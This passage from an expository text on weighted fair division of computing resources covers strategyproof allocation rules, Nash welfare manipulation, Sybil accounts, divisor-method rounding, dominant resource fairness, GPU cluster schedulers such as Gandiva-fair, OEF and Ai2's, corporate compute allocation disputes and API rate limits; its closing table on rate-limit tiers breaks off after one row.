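In *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2017) characterized every strategyproof rule that divides whole items between two agents with additive valuations. Suppose agents P and Q both value the same machine more than all the others combined, and the rule gives it to P. P must then get that machine whenever P values it more than the rest combined, however much Q wants it, because otherwise one of them could gain by changing its report. Every machine therefore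 has an agent who controls it in this sense.

This can be very unfair. Suppose P values five machines at 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, while Q values them at 1,000, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If P controls the first machine, Q gets at most 4 out of 1,004. If Q got that machine and P got the other four, P would have 4 out of 9 and Q would have 1,000 out of 1,004.

Envy-freeness up to one item (EF1) allows an agent to control one machine but not two together, since those might be the only two the other agent wants. The only strategyproof rules that prevent an agent from controlling two machines let each agent pick one machine from its own pool and give the rest of that pool to the other agent. With five or more machines, one pool has at least three. Suppose P's pool has exactly three, each worth 1 to P. P gets one and Q gets two. If Q then picks the only machine in its own pool that P wants, also worth 1, P values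 its own bundle at 1 and Q's at 3, or 2 after removing one machine. A larger pool is even worse for P, so no strategyproof rule is EF1 for five or more machines.

A rule for arbitrary weights also has to handle equal ones, so none can be both strategyproof and WEF1.

Requiring Pareto optimality as well as strategyproofness leaves even fewer rules to choose from. Suksompong notes that, with equal weights, only serial dictatorship satisfies both. Under that rule, one agent takes everything it wants, then the next chooses from what is left. Amanatidis and colleagues find slightly more options when two agents place some value on every item. One agent may take all the items but one, or one agent may own a single item and the other all the rest, with a swap if both prefer it. These rules are still close to dictatorships, and weights could be used for little more than choosing the dictator.

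### A lie that pays under Nash welfare

Suppose three developers with equal weights share four machines. The example comes from Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer's true values | 3.9 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 |
| First developer's false report | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
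| Second developer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third developer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If everyone is honest, the second developer gets machine 2, the first gets machine 3, and the third gets machines 1 and 4. The product of their values is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. Moving machine 1 to the first developer would lower the product to 5.9, and moving machine 4 would lower it to 5.8.

The false report makes machine 4 look as valuable to the first developer as machine 3. The highest product is now 4, which comes from giving the first developer machines 3 and 4 and the third developer only machine 1. The first developer's true value rises from 2 to 2.9.

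The first developer can see that lying is attractive without knowing the others' reports. An honest report can leave it with as little as 2, while the false one guarantees at least 2.9. Psomas and Verma call a rule obviously manipulable if some lie improves an agent's worst or best possible result. They proved that every rule that always maximizes Nash welfare is obviously manipulable, even with three agents and four items. MWNW is therefore obviously manipulable too, since it maximizes Nash welfare when the weights are equal.

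Picking sequences can also be manipulated, but less obviously. X, the developer hurt by a larger weight, could have recovered its loss by pretending to prefer machine 3 to machine 2, but it would have needed to know what Y and Z wanted. Psomas and Verma proved that taking turns in a repeated order is not obviously manipulable, and their argument extends to any fixed order, including one based on weights. An honest developer that picks at turn t gets at least its t-th favourite machine, and if everyone else ranks the machines as it does, no lie can do better.

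A developer can also gain by declining a machine it wants when machines become available one at a time and the operator gives each to the least-served developer that asks for it. *Online fair division with arbitrary entitlements* (Chatterjee, Sen and Wang, 2023) recounts a case with three equally entitled agents, in which ties are broken at random. The first agent wants all three items, the second wants items 1 and 3, and the third wants only item 2. If the first agent asks for everything, it gets 9/8 items on average. If it declines item 1, it gets 5/4 on average, because the second agent receives that item and the first is still among the least served when item 2 arrives.

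They also show that a weighted lottery for each item removes this incentive. Each agent that asks for the item wins it with a probability proportional to its weight, regardless of earlier wins. An agent that declines a useful item therefore only loses its chance to get it. However, an unlucky agent can end up with nothing.

### How much a liar can gain from divisible resources

In the earlier example, A and B have weights 1 and 2 and share training and inference time. A values training time at 3 and inference time at 1, while B values each at 1. MWNW gives A a bundle worth 2 and B a bundle worth 4/3.

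Now B claims to value training time twice as much as inference time. If A gets a fraction t of the training time, the score becomes 3t × (3 − 2t)², which is highest at t = 1/2. B gets half the training time and all the inference time, worth 1.5 to B, while A's value falls from 2 to 1.5. B's value rises further, to about 1.56, as its claim approaches A's real ratio of three to one.

Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023) report in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* that an agent can at most double its value by lying when the operator fixes the kinds of resource in advance. This limit comes from earlier work on markets and also holds for unequal entitlements. Bei and colleagues proved the same limit for cake cutting with equal weights, where agents can also lie about where one kind of resource ends and another begins. Honest agents are also protected, because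 a division that is WEF according to the reports is WEF for every agent that reports truthfully. In the example, A still gets more than the 4/3 that WPROP requires.

If all agents lie, the outcome can be studied at an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own report. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2016) proves that with additive valuations, the weighted geometric mean of the agents' values in equilibrium is at least half the best possible. But when agents need resources in fixed ratios, such as processors and memory, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of agents.

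They recommend a mechanism called Trading Post, in which each agent divides its budget among the resources directly. An agent that accounts for 30% of the spending on a resource gets 30% of it. This limits the loss to the same factor of two for all concave valuations, and nearly eliminates it when agents need resources in fixed ratios. An agent can raise the price of a resource only by spending on it, so pretending to want a resource uses up some of its budget. These results also hold when budgets are unequal.

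### Buying honesty by discarding resources

The Partial Allocation mechanism, from Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, makes MWNW strategyproof for divisible resources by withholding part of every bundle. It first finds the MWNW allocation, then works out what the others would have received without agent i. Agent i keeps the fraction

fᵢ = (product of vⱼ^wⱼ with i present / product of vⱼ^wⱼ without i)^(1/wᵢ),

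where both products cover every agent j except i. The more an agent's presence costs the others, the less it keeps.

Agent i does best by reporting truthfully because its final value, raised to the power wᵢ, equals the full weighted Nash product divided by the second product above. Agent i's report cannot affect the second product, and the rule maximizes the full product when i reports truthfully.

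In the example, A's presence lowers B's value from 2 to 4/3, so A keeps (2/3)², or 4/9, of its bundle. B's presence lowers A's value from 4 to 2, and B keeps the square root of 1/2, about 71%. The results compare badly with simply giving A a third of everything and B two thirds, a split that ignores reports and so leaves no room for lying:

| Rule | Value to A | Value to B | Can lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
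| MWNW, both honest | 2 | 1.33 | yes |
| MWNW, B claims a ratio of two to one | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| Partial Allocation | 0.89 | 0.94 | no |
| Fixed split by weight | 1.33 | 1.33 | no |

Partial Allocation does better when agents want different things. If P can use only newer chips and R only older ones, neither reduces what the other can get, so both keep their full bundles, while a fixed split would waste much of the chip time. Cole and colleagues proved that everyone keeps at least 1/e, or 37%, of its MWNW value. For weights of 1, 2 and 4, their formula guarantees P 40%, Q 43% and R 53%. The fixed split guarantees them only 14%, 29% and 57%, so Partial Allocation guarantees the smaller claimants, P and Q, much more and R slightly less.

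No strategyproof rule can guarantee everyone much more. Cole and colleagues showed that, even with equal weights, the guarantee for n agents can't exceed (n + 1)/2n of the MWNW value, which is 3/4 for two agents and approaches 1/2 as n grows. Better guarantees are possible in crowded markets. Their second rule guarantees each agent at least 20/21 of its MWNW value if everyone has a budget of 1 and every resource would have a market price of at least 20. An API provider with many equal customers and few kinds of service might meet these conditions.

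An operator can also discard less by tolerating some lying. For equal weights, Bei and colleagues describe a family of rules with a setting c between 0 and 1. Lying can multiply a participant's value by at most 2^(1 − c), and each participant keeps at least e^(−c) of its value. At c = 1/2, lying adds at most about 41%, and each participant keeps at least about 61%.

Dividing whole items requires no such sacrifice when valuations are matroid-rank, so that each added item is worth either 0 or 1. Suksompong and Teh proved that MWNW, with the tie-breaking described earlier, is then group-strategyproof for any weights, which means no group of agents can all gain by coordinating false reports. Suppose P can use licences a and b, and Q can use only b. If P hides its use for a to look needier, it can at most get b instead of a, and b is worth no more to it.

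### When every account brings its own weight

A developer can also pose as several parties by creating false identities, which is called a Sybil attack. If the operator gives every account a weight of 1, the attack works under any rule that respects weights.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, give an example in which a reward worth 10 is divided equally among all accounts, and each account costs 0.1 to open. If the other developers have three accounts between them, a developer nets 2.4 with one account, 3.8 with two, and about 6.8 with 14, which is the most profitable number.

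The others can do the same, and with four developers, each opens 18 or 19 accounts in equilibrium. Each still gets a quarter of the reward on average, but together they spend three quarters of its value on accounts. Cheaper accounts wouldn't reduce this waste, because developers would just open more of them. This is a particular danger with AI agents, since a developer can start another copy whenever an extra claim is worth more than the cost of running it.

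The obvious remedy is to give a weight to each principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agents act, and divide that weight among its agents. If R runs four agents with a weight of 1 each, R still gets 40 of the 70 node-hours. Under MWNW, this also works for different kinds of divisible resources, as long as the agents report R's true valuation. In market terms, R has the same budget, split four ways. But the limit on a liar's gain applies when each party makes a single report, so it may not cover a principal whose agents tell different lies.

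Partial Allocation is not neutral in this way. If P, Q and R share 70 identical hours, P keeps about 4.0, Q 8.6 and R 21.2, and the operator discards the other 36. If R split into four agents, they would keep only 15.9 hours between them. If P and Q merged, they would keep 14.2 hours instead of a combined 12.6. The rule can therefore reward developers for merging, even though it gives them no incentive to misreport their values.

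### Splitting and merging when machines are whole

Dividing a principal's weight among its agents does not always stop it from gaining by splitting when the operator has to round shares to whole machines. In the ten-agent instance, where one claimant has a weight of 100 and nine have a weight of 1, Adams' method gives each of them one of the ten machines. Suppose the large claimant splits into ten agents with a weight of 10 each. All 19 agents now have an equal claim to a first machine. If the operator breaks ties at random, the large claimant's agents get 100/19, or about 5.3, machines on average.

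If the claimant went further and split into a hundred agents of weight 1, it would average 9.2 machines, its exact share. With a thousand agents of weight 0.1, it would average 9.9, because Adams' method ignores weights until every agent has had a turn. Breaking ties in favour of smaller weights doesn't help, since the claimant could create 101 agents with weights just below 1 and take all ten machines. MWNW has the same weakness here, because every choice of ten winners with one machine each gets the same score.

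Jefferson's method has the opposite problem: developers can gain by merging. Suppose three developers with weights 5, 2 and 2 share two machines. Each machine goes to the developer with the lowest (t + 1)/w, where t is the number of machines it already has and w is its weight. The large developer's value is 1/5 for the first machine and 2/5 for the second, while each small developer's is 1/2, so the large one gets both. If the small developers merge, their combined weight of 4 gives them a value of 1/4, and they get the second machine.

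Both effects come from rounding. A divisor method in effect divides every weight by the same number, chosen so that the rounded results add up to the number of machines. Adams' method rounds up, so a developer that splits into more agents has more chances to get a fraction rounded up to a whole machine. Jefferson's method rounds down, so two developers that merge can combine fractions they would each have lost into a whole machine.

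Webster's method rounds to the nearest whole number, so a party can gain by splitting into agents whose shares are just large enough to round up. Suppose two equal claimants share 30 machines and get 15 each. If one of them splits into 20 agents, each with a twentieth of its weight, those agents get one machine each, for a total of 20, and the honest claimant gets only 10.

| Method | Manoeuvre | Machines before | Machines after |
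|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Claimant with weight 100 splits into ten | 1 | 5.3 on average |
| Webster | One of two equal claimants splits into 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Jefferson | Two small claimants merge | 0 | 1 |

When machines are identical, splitting never gets a system more of them under Jefferson's method, because rounding several parts down cannot give more than rounding their sum down. Splitting can help when the machines are of different kinds. X, which was worse off after its weight rose from 2.2 to 2.5, could get its original bundle back by moving the extra 0.3 to a second account, which would never get a turn.

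Merging is harder to condemn than splitting. Two small teams that pool their claims to get one machine and take turns using it have not deceived anyone. In the example, their exact combined share was 0.89 of a machine, so receiving one is closer to what they are owed than receiving none. An operator might offer to pool small claims itself.

### The cost of not checking identities

An operator that doesn't know who is behind each account may want a rule that treats all accounts alike, is strategyproof, and gives nobody a reason to open a second account. For cake cutting, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna proved that no such rule can guarantee each of n participants more than 1/2^(n − 1) of the cake by their own valuation.

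Consider a cake that everyone values in the same way. A participant who adds one false account must not gain, so two accounts together can receive no more than a single account would have received without the extra one. The share per account must therefore at least halve each time the number of accounts rises by one. In the worst case, the total that all participants receive is at most n/2^(n − 1) of the cake:

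| Participants | Most that each can count on | Most that all receive together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% |

They also describe a rule that reaches this limit on average. It cuts the cake into n pieces that every participant values equally and assigns them at random, but delivers them only with probability n/2^(n − 1), and otherwise everyone gets nothing. With ten developers, the cluster would stand idle about 98% of the time. No operator would accept this, so in practice the operator has to check something.

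An operator may be able to check payments instead of identities. If it divides the resource in proportion to money paid, neither splitting nor merging accounts changes a party's total. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna call such rules pro-rata, and note that the simplest version wastes nothing and resists Sybils but favours participants with more capital. The weighted lottery works similarly for whole machines, since a principal's chance of winning each machine depends only on the combined weight of its agents that request it.

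Even pro-rata division can fail if agents act independently after a developer has created them. Suppose each request to a shared model becomes less valuable as total traffic rises. Eleven developers each choose how many requests to send, and each holds back a little because its own traffic slows its own work. If one of them delegates the decision to 11 agents that each pursue their own payoff, those agents hold back much less as a group, and the other developers respond by sending fewer requests. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna borrow a model of this kind from competition between firms. In it, the delegating developer's payoff rises from 0.69 to 2.26, while each other developer's payoff falls from 0.69 to 0.21. Delegating to independent agents makes the threat of heavy traffic credible, whereas the others could doubt that a developer sending more requests under its own name would keep doing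 so.

### What the operator has to know

The checks a weighted rule needs depend on where the weights come from and on whether the resource is divisible:

| Basis of the weights | Divisible resource | Whole machines |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Each payment is real and counts once | The same, and which accounts share a principal |
| People represented | Each person is real and counts once | The same, and which accounts share a principal |
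| Need, or one equal claim per developer | Which accounts share a principal | Which accounts share a principal |

Entitlements are easiest to verify when they are based on payment, because an operator can check a bill without knowing who controls the account. Basing them on the number of users does not prevent identity splitting, since a developer can invent users as easily as accounts. To allocate by need, an operator has to check identity and also get some evidence of the need, because several accounts could claim the same shortage.

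For whole machines, the operator should combine all of a principal's accounts before rounding, then let the principal divide its machines among its agents. If it cannot link accounts reliably, it can allocate machine-hours in proportion to payment or use the weighted lottery. Jefferson's method is a third option if the machines are identical and the operator doesn't mind small claimants pooling their weights. None of these options is safe if each new account adds weight. A provider that sets one quota per API key, for instance, needs to limit how many keys each customer can hold.

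## Sharing GPU clusters by weight

Real clusters are harder to divide than the examples so far, in which developers shared identical hours or machines that each had a fixed value to them. A job needs processors, memory and network capacity in fixed ratios, so extra processors are useless without matching memory. Newer chips are faster than older ones by an amount that depends on the job. Chaudhary, Ramjee and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters for Deep Learning*, found that a V100 GPU ran one of their seven test models 25% faster than the much older K80, and another more than six times as fast. Large jobs need all their chips, sometimes 128 or more, at the same time. Demand also changes from hour to hour, so a fixed share can be idle in the morning and far too small in the afternoon.

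### Several resources in fixed ratios

The best-known rule for jobs that need several resources is dominant resource fairness (DRF), which Ghodsi and colleagues introduced in 2011. An agent's dominant resource is the one of which its tasks use the largest fraction of the total supply, and its dominant share is the fraction of that resource it holds. DRF raises all dominant shares together until a resource runs out. In the weighted form, the shares stay in proportion to the weights:

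xᵢ · dᵢ = λwᵢ for every agent i.

Here xᵢ is the number of tasks agent i runs, dᵢ is the fraction of its dominant resource that one task uses, and λ is as large as the supply allows.

Suppose A and B share 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is CPU. With equal weights, A runs three tasks and B runs two, which uses all 9 CPUs and gives each agent a dominant share of 2/3.

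With weights of 2 and 1, A's dominant share must be twice B's, so A runs three tasks for each of B's. Memory now runs out first, when A has about 4.15 tasks and B about 1.38. (An agent can run a fraction of a task by running it part of the time.)

| | A's tasks | B's tasks | A's dominant share | B's dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split, equal weights | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DRF, equal weights | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
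| Fixed split, weights 2 and 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| DRF, weights 2 and 1 | 4.15 | 1.38 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The fixed split gives each agent a share of every resource in proportion to its weight. DRF lets both agents run 33% more tasks than the fixed split does when their weights are equal, and 38% more when they are unequal. All agents always gain by the same percentage, because the fixed split already makes dominant shares proportional to the weights and DRF scales them all up by the same factor.

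The result matches the weights less closely when tasks can't be split. A scheduler (the program that decides which jobs run) can give each new task to the agent with the smallest dominant share per unit of weight. With weights of 2 and 1, A and B are tied once A has three tasks and B has one. If A gets the next task, they finish with four and one. If B gets it, they finish with three and two, the same as under equal weights. A then gains nothing from its larger weight, though it still has the three tasks that the fixed split would give it.

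### Which guarantees survive

Weighted DRF keeps all its main guarantees when tasks are divisible. The comparison with the fixed split shows that it satisfies WPROP. It also satisfies WEF. B's dominant share is λ times its weight, so B holds at most that share of any resource. If A had B's bundle, A's dominant share could be no larger than that. So A values B's bundle at no more than λ per unit of B's weight, and A already has λ per unit of its own weight.

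If every task needs some of every resource, the outcome is Pareto optimal, because once one resource runs out, nobody can add a task unless somebody else gives one up.

The rule is also strategyproof. Suppose A lies about the ratio it needs. If B ends up with at least as many tasks as before, B uses at least as much of the resource that originally ran out, and A cannot run more tasks with what remains. If B ends up with fewer, λ has fallen, so A holds less of its true dominant resource than when it was honest. The weights only fix the ratio between the shares in this argument. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah extended the weighted rule in 2012 to tasks that don't need every resource, and proved that groups cannot gain by lying together either.

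Under DRF, a larger weight never hurts its holder, and a new agent never helps the existing ones. But adding resources can hurt an agent. If the operator doubles the memory to 36 GB, A's dominant share per task halves to 1/9. DRF then gives A more tasks, which take CPUs from B, and B has no use for the extra memory. With equal weights, A rises from 3 tasks to 4.5 and B falls from 2 to 1.5. With weights of 2 and 1, A rises from 4.15 to 6 and B falls from 1.38 to 1.

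### The argument for proportional fairness

DRF with equal weights leaves 4 GB of memory idle. The rule that maximizes Nash welfare, which network engineers call proportional fairness, uses all of both resources by giving A 4.09 tasks and B 1.64. B runs fewer tasks than under DRF but still more than under the fixed split.

Thomas Bonald and James Roberts argued in 2014 that cluster operators should prefer proportional fairness to DRF. They modelled jobs that arrive at random and leave when they finish, and concluded from analysis and simulation that proportional fairness balances efficiency and fairness significantly better.

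Finishing times can change the comparison between DRF and proportional fairness. Suppose A has 12 task-hours of work and B has 8. Under DRF, both finish after four hours. Under proportional fairness, A finishes after 2 hours and 56 minutes, more than an hour earlier. B then has the cluster to itself, speeds up to running three tasks at once, and still finishes after four hours.

Bonald and Roberts also thought strategyproofness unimportant when arrivals are random. A user can gain by lying under proportional fairness, but which lie pays depends on what else is running. Suppose B exaggerates the memory it needs, and every agent has the same weight:

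| Memory B claims per task | B's tasks against one agent like A | Against two | Against three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB (the truth) | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 2 GB | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 4 GB | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.13 |

The false claim reserves memory that A's tasks would have used, which leaves more CPUs for B. Claiming 4 GB helps B against one rival but hurts it against two. A modest exaggeration helps B in all three cases, though, and a user who submits similar jobs every day could discover that. Under DRF with one rival, B would still run two tasks if it claimed 2 GB, but only 1.8 if it claimed 4 GB.

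Users manipulate schedulers. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, an October 2026 account by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research laboratory, cites an example from the original DRF paper. A search company offered dedicated machines only to jobs that kept them busy, so users added infinite loops to their code. The worst-case loss that Brânzei and colleagues found for resources needed in fixed ratios also counts against proportional fairness here.

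Weights can also have little effect under proportional fairness. In the example, doubling A's weight changes nothing, because both resources are already full and B would have to stop four tasks to free the 4 GB A needs for one more. The allocation stays at 4.09 and 1.64 until A's weight is more than ten times B's. That allocation still satisfies WEF and WPROP, but a customer who had paid to double its weight would have reason to complain. Proportional fairness therefore best suits a cluster where one organisation owns all the jobs or the scheduler measures what they use. DRF is safer where customers pay for their weights and state their own needs.

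### Trading old chips for new ones

Treating each generation of GPU as a separate resource doesn't make DRF work for a mixed cluster. As Mo, Xu and Lau point out in *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2024), a job that needs memory cannot use network capacity instead, but a job that prefers a new GPU can usually run on an old one.

Gandiva-fair, the scheduler that Chaudhary and colleagues built at Microsoft Research India, handles this in two steps. It first entitles each user to a share of every GPU generation equal to the user's share of the tickets, which serve as weights. In a cluster of 5,000 V100s and 10,000 P100s, a user with 20% of the tickets is entitled to 1,000 V100s and 2,000 P100s. The scheduler then automatically trades GPUs between users, much as P, Q and R exchanged hours on newer and older GPUs.

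The trades depend on how much each user's jobs speed up on faster GPUs. Suppose one user's jobs run 1.25 times as fast on a V100 as on a K80, and another's run five times as fast. If the second user trades four K80s for one of the first user's V100s, the first gains the equivalent of 2.75 K80s and the second gains the equivalent of one. Gandiva-fair measures the speedups itself by moving jobs between GPUs. In a test on 200 GPUs, jobs progressed faster with trading than under a version that only enforced fair shares.

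Mo and colleagues found two weaknesses in this design, which they show with three equally entitled users, one slow GPU and one fast one. The fast GPU runs the users' jobs two, three and four times as fast, respectively. Throughput is measured in slow GPUs:

| Allocation | First user (2×) | Second user (3×) | Third user (4×) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of each GPU | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 4.00 |
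| Gandiva-fair | 1.18 | 1.41 | 1.76 | 4.35 |
| Gandiva-fair, first user claims 2.8× | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.76 | 4.33 |
| Alternative from Mo and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 4.50 |

The first user trades its time on the fast GPU to the others. By exaggerating its speedup, it makes the second user give more in return. The outcome when all users report honestly is also not envy-free, because the third user gets 44% of the fast GPU and would prefer the second user's 47%.

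In the alternative, the first user takes the slow GPU and the others split the fast one. This allocation also maximizes Nash welfare. It removes the envy and raises the total, but the first user gains nothing from sharing. A larger weight would help. If the first user's weight doubled, MWNW would also give it a quarter of the fast GPU, raising its throughput to 1.5.

Mo and colleagues' scheduler, OEF, finds such allocations by maximizing total throughput subject to fairness conditions. On 24 GPUs of several types, it raised training throughput by up to 32% compared with earlier schedulers and shortened job completion times by up to 19%. The operator must choose between two modes. One is strategyproof and is meant for tenants who compete with one another. The other is meant for users who can be trusted to report honestly. It is envy-free and guarantees each user at least the throughput it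 would get from an equal share of every GPU type. The basic conditions assume equal claims, but OEF can also accommodate users with different priorities.

### Large jobs and unused shares

Gandiva-fair gives the unused part of a user's weighted share to other users with jobs to run. Suppose users A and B each have two 2-GPU jobs on eight GPUs when C arrives with a single 2-GPU job. With equal tickets, C is due 2.67 GPUs but can use only two, so A and B divide the remaining six.

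Filling idle GPUs with smaller jobs can leave users with large jobs short of their fair share. Chaudhary and colleagues describe three users with equal claims to a four-GPU server. Each user has two jobs. The first user's jobs need one GPU each, the second's need two and the third's need four. When a lottery chose the next job and smaller ones filled any gaps, the third user averaged about 0.95 GPUs instead of the 1.33 it was due, because its jobs could never fit into a gap. Gandiva-fair instead adapts stride scheduling, which resembles a picking sequence because the next turn goes to the job that has had the least time relative to its tickets. This gave each user exactly a third of the GPU time within six scheduling intervals.

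Language models make this problem more common because their jobs often need many GPUs at once and, according to *GFS* (2025), wait longer in queues than conventional deep-learning jobs. NVIDIA describes two teams with identical priorities and entitlements, one of which runs job after job while the other's single job never starts. A scheduler that recalculates fair shares at each moment, without tracking past use, has no record of this imbalance. NVIDIA addresses this by tracking past use and favouring teams that have been waiting, so that each team receives its fair share over days or weeks. This adjustment applies only to spare capacity, and each team keeps its guaranteed quota.

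Kafonek and Dorsey (2026) report in *No Idle GPUs* that teams at Runway, a company that trains video-generation models, also have reserved capacity for critical work and can borrow whatever others leave idle. When the owner wants its capacity back, the scheduler preempts (stops) the borrower's job. GPU utilization rose by more than 20 percentage points.

Preemption lets an owner reclaim lent GPUs, but a borrower's long training job may lose hours or days of progress if it has not saved its state. Borrowed GPU hours are therefore worth less than owned ones, and a scheduler that counts both equally overstates what the borrower received.

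### Time budgets at the Allen Institute

Ai2's account shows what can happen when a cluster has no effective weights. About 150 researchers share thousands of GPUs, in clusters of 88 to 1,024, and want two to three times as many as there are. Under the old scheduler, they labelled jobs by priority and could protect them from preemption, up to a limit for each team.

Researchers at Ai2 gave up nothing by marking a job high priority, so eventually every job that ran had one. They also held GPUs with idle jobs because they couldn't otherwise start a debugging session quickly. Ai2 tried controlling priorities more tightly and then gave important projects their own GPUs, but those sat idle whenever a team wasn't ready to use them.

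Under the new scheduler, managers give each research programme a percentage of GPU time, and the programme's own managers divide that among their projects. A project with half of a programme's 70% is guaranteed 35% of the cluster's time, however many jobs are waiting elsewhere. Jobs outside the budget can still run, but they can be preempted. Holding a GPU with an idle job now uses up the team's own budget.

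PyTorchKR's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean summary of the project, reports the results of a 30-day trial. Teams received 98% of the GPU time they had been promised, and the worst-served of 15 team allocations received 90%. Jobs occupied 98% of available GPU time both before and after the change. The 90th-percentile wait for debugging jobs fell from two hours to 30 seconds. Repairs that needed human intervention fell by 74%, because jobs now leave faulty machines automatically after their guaranteed minimum running time.

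Interactive sessions now have protection for at most eight hours, which researchers find less convenient. Large jobs can still wait a long time because free GPUs are scattered across the cluster, a problem Ai2 is investigating.

Ai2's managers set the weights by judging each project's likely impact before its jobs exist. This expresses a task's importance as a number, whereas P, Q and R had no agreed unit for it when they compared their claims. The number is still only a manager's opinion, but researchers can see it and dispute it. In the trial, the scheduler followed the budgets closely, but none of these figures show whether the budgets went to the most valuable research.

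The four systems set weights and use idle capacity in different ways:

| Scheduler | Source of the weights | Unused share |
|---|---|---|
| Gandiva-fair | Tickets assigned to users' jobs | Goes to other active users |
| OEF | Equal claims, with optional priorities | No separate step; all GPUs enter one calculation |
| Runway | Reserved team quotas | Others borrow it until the owner needs it |
| Ai2 | Managers' judgment of likely impact | Unprotected jobs can use it |

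### When executives can take a share back

A scheduler can only enforce the shares it is given, and AI companies may change those shares. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, The Wall Street Journal, October 2026) describes how this affected Noam Shazeer, a prominent AI researcher whom Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favour of another project. Soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. *硅谷AI现状*, from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes steps in to move resources to projects he considers important.

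Less famous researchers have had similar experiences. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg report, quotes Andrew Dai, a researcher who left Google to found a company because he didn't expect to get enough computing power for his project. Dai said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work.

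A weighted rule could have helped with the 2024 pause. Suppose a project is entitled to 10% of GPU time over a year and gets none in the first quarter. A scheduler that tracks time over the whole year would raise its share to 13.3% for the other three quarters. The large run could still have had all its chips at once, but its team would have had to give the time back later. Researchers who knew when they would get their time back might have been less likely to abandon their projects.

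The rule would have done much less for Shazeer's team. If executives can change the weights at any time, they can cut a team's allocation by cutting its weight. The scheduler will enforce the cut, and WEF and WPROP will both hold at the new weights. Published weights would at least have shown how large the cut was and which project gained. To protect the team, Google would also have had to promise not to change the weights before a certain date, or to compensate the team if it did.

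Google has good reasons not to make that promise. It owns the machines, and a team has a claim to them only if the company has given it one. Fixed shares would also have made it harder to redirect computing power to language models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Google says it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for assigning resources to its most important priorities. Ai2's system is a compromise because managers still set priorities, but in advance rather than job by job.

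Google has tried something close to a weighted rule. At Google Brain, which it merged with DeepMind in 2023, researchers received credits to buy chip time at prices that changed with demand. The credits worked as budgets, much like those in the market version of MWNW. Anna Goldie, another former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that colleagues pooled their credits and used one another's while the owners slept or were on holiday. Credits can divide a pool fairly, but they don't protect its size. Google still keeps a pool for individual researchers, but Dai says it shrinks when the company trains large models.

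The same problem exists between whole divisions. 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026), which retells a Reuters report, says Google Cloud executives expected a change of management at DeepMind in August to ease their conflict over TPUs, Google's own AI chips. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai said in October that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on computing capacity, even though this can limit Cloud's sales.

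If DeepMind has first claim on shared capacity, Cloud gets only what DeepMind leaves. If DeepMind instead had a weight of 4 and Cloud a weight of 1, Cloud would be due a fifth of the capacity, however much DeepMind wanted. To adopt such a rule, Google would have to decide that it owes Cloud's customers some capacity even when its own researchers could use all of it. Dai told Bloomberg that a startup that pays for a year of computing power under contract can expect to get it, because "No one's going to take it away from you."

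## Token counters and API quotas for shared models

Most developers buy access to a model that many other customers use at the same time, which is less definite than renting machines under contract. Suppose the model can process 70,000 tokens a minute, and P, Q and R share it with weights 1, 2 and 4. The provider could set fixed rate limits of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens a minute. Each customer then gets its weighted share when all three are busy, but when R is idle, its 40,000 tokens a minute go unused while P and Q have requests waiting.

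Weighted sharing instead divides the capacity among whoever has requests waiting, in proportion to their weights:

| | P | Q | R | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits, all busy | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Fixed limits, R idle | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Doubled limits, R idle | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Weighted sharing, R idle | 23,300 | 46,700 | 0 | 0 |

As the third row shows, a provider can keep fixed limits and waste less capacity by promising more than it has. But if all three then send as much as their limits allow, they request 140,000 tokens a minute, and the limits don't determine who has to wait.

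### What a customer's limit depends on

Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company's guide for customers of its Claude models, describes every limit as a maximum and not a guaranteed minimum. Anthropic places each organisation on a tier automatically, according to its usage history and account standing. In December 2026, the standard tiers had these limits for two of its models:

| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Input tokens a minute, Opus 5.5 | Input tokens a minute, Fable 5.2 |
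|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 2 million | 0.5 million |
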